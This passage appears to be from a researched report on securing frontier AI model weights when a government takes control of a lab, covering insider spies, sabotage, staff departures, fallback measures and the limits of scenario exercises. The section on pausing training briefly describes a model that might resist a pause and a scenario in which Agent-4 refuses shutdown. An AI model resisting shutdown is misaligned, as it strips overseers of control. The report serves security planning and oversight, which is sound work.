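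The professionals Dean polled in January 2025 gave a 51 percent chance that 200 top researchers in a US government project would include at least one spy or coerced person, even if the government selected them to avoid this. If the risks are independent, that implies about a 0.36 percent chance per person, and cutting the group to 50 would lower the overall chance to about 16 percent. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that hardware is also a risk, because a national project built with existing parts could include components that China has already compromised.

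Sabotage is easier to hide during a move. If an attacker alters training code or data so that a model performs slightly worse, engineers may blame the new machines and spend weeks investigating them. Dean expects early sabotage to be covert because a lasting bug can delay a rival for weeks or months. The clearest precedent is Stuxnet, malicious software that destroyed roughly a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges on an isolated network while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Dean forecasts that by December 2027 Chinese sabotage will slow the US project by only 5 percent, while US sabotage will slow the Chinese project by 40 percent. But he assumes that American AI will be much better at hacking by then.

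Key staff may also leave. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. He returned within days and the mass departure never happened, but the episode shows how quickly staff can organise against a change of control. In AI 2027, losing some employees does little harm because AI already does most of the research. A lab that still relied on its engineers to run its defences would suffer more, since intruders would gain time if the people who understand the monitoring system resigned first.

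Marriott's 2016 purchase of the hotel group Starwood is a close business parallel to the breach that nobody is responsible for noticing. Intruders had already been in Starwood's guest database for two years, and Marriott did not discover them until September 2018. Britain's data regulator estimated that the breach affected 339 million guest records worldwide.

Whoever takes over a lab could inherit an intruder, along with the lab's mistaken belief that there is none. The Washington Times (2024) reported a story from Gladstone's Edouard Harris about a lab security official who was not worried about Chinese theft, because no similar model had appeared in China. But a state that stole a model for its own hackers to use would have no reason to reveal it.

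Ondrejka writes that when Hugging Face's security team investigated the July break-in, safety controls on commercial AI services blocked the team, so it used a Chinese model instead. A new controller should make sure in advance that its investigators have tools they can use.

### Fallbacks if a transfer cannot wait

Most of these measures work better together than alone. The times are rough estimates.

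| Measure | Time needed | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change who has authority but leave the weights in place | Days | No new copy to steal | Dependence on the lab's present defences and staff |
| Delete copies and close connections | Days to weeks | Fewer ways in and out | Slower research and interrupted services |
| Delay the announcement | None | Less warning for rivals | Few people can prepare |
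| Use a small emergency facility | Short, if it already exists | Strong protection for one model | No large training runs |
| Pause training | Hours to days | Fewer new copies, and engineers free for security work | A smaller lead |
| Reverse the transfer | Weeks or longer | Returns authority to the previous owner | A second handover |

The safest first step is usually to transfer authority alone. A government could take a veto over new copies of the model, releases and training runs while the same security team continued to guard the same servers. Officials would have to accept that a foreign state might already have breached those servers. They would also depend on engineers who might oppose them, so they would need their own people to monitor the logs.

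Deleting copies and closing connections helps secure a lab no matter who owns it, though the lab has to check that it isn't deleting its only good backup. Deciding who loses access is harder. OpenBrain cuts the number of people with access to its main secrets from 2,000 to 300 in four months, but it can do so because AI has taken over much of their work. A real lab that did the same without that help might bring its research almost to a stop.

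Delaying the announcement costs no money, and the announcement is one of the most important factors in the simple model of theft risk. But secrecy does not work against a rival with spies inside the lab. In AI 2027, OpenBrain restricts knowledge of Agent-2 to a small group that includes a few dozen officials, and Chinese intelligence knows about it anyway. A leak could also make employees angrier than an open announcement would. A short delay, long enough to close unused accounts and get investigators in place, is easier to justify than months of concealment.

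Nevo suggests that the pilot sites in his plan could also serve as emergency facilities. They would not have to support pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A government could therefore keep using the protected model while work on its successor stopped or stayed somewhere less secure. This works only if the government started building the sites before the crisis. Moving the model there also creates another opportunity for theft.

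Pausing training would stop the constant production of new checkpoints and give the security team time. It would not protect the weights that already exist, and decision-makers may refuse to pause. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety team asks for a pause when DeepCent is only two months behind. In almost all the games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran, the facilitator gave the leading team the option to delay deployment over safety concerns, and no team took it. A very capable model might also resist. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* explores a version of AI 2027 in which Agent-4 does not accept being shut down. Whoever orders a pause needs a way to enforce it that does not rely on the model's cooperation.

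A transfer is easier to reverse if the government plans for reversal from the start. It should record every copy of the weights and every person it briefs, and keep the lab's old management accounts locked but recoverable. If the weights at the new site are encrypted, destroying the keys makes those copies useless, unless someone has taken the keys or an unencrypted copy. Handing the lab back would still repeat the risks of the first handover, and officials would keep whatever they had learned.

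None of these fallbacks can undo a theft. A government that discovers a theft can only close the route the attackers used, improve its defences against whatever the stolen model can do, and protect the next model better.

### Plausible chains of events and their probability

A scenario can show that a chain of events is possible and where it could be stopped. The theft of Agent-2 requires insider credentials, a flaw in confidential computing, an update and a fast outbound connection. A lab can check its own systems for each of these and start with whichever is easiest to remove. An exercise can do the same for decisions, for example by revealing that nobody knows who may order the connections closed. Girven says the purpose of RAND's exercises is preparedness rather than prediction.

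Each added detail makes such a chain of events less likely. If a theft needs five steps, and each has a 70 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has about a 17 percent chance. The chance of theft by any route is higher, because many other sequences also end in theft. In Dean's November 2024 poll, 21 of 27 people agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from a US company before 2030, but they did not have to agree on how.

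Counting outcomes across games does not solve the problem. The 43 games of Intelligence Rising shared most of their rules, so the frequency of theft in them partly reflects how easy the designers made it. The exercise that the AI 2027 team runs has a similar limit. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes about a dozen players taking roles such as the US president and the AI itself, with each half-hour round covering a few months. AI abilities advance at the pace that AI 2027 forecast. The players can learn what they would do in that world, but not how likely that world is. AI 2027 also drew on about 25 earlier tabletop exercises, so later games that resemble its story do not independently confirm it.
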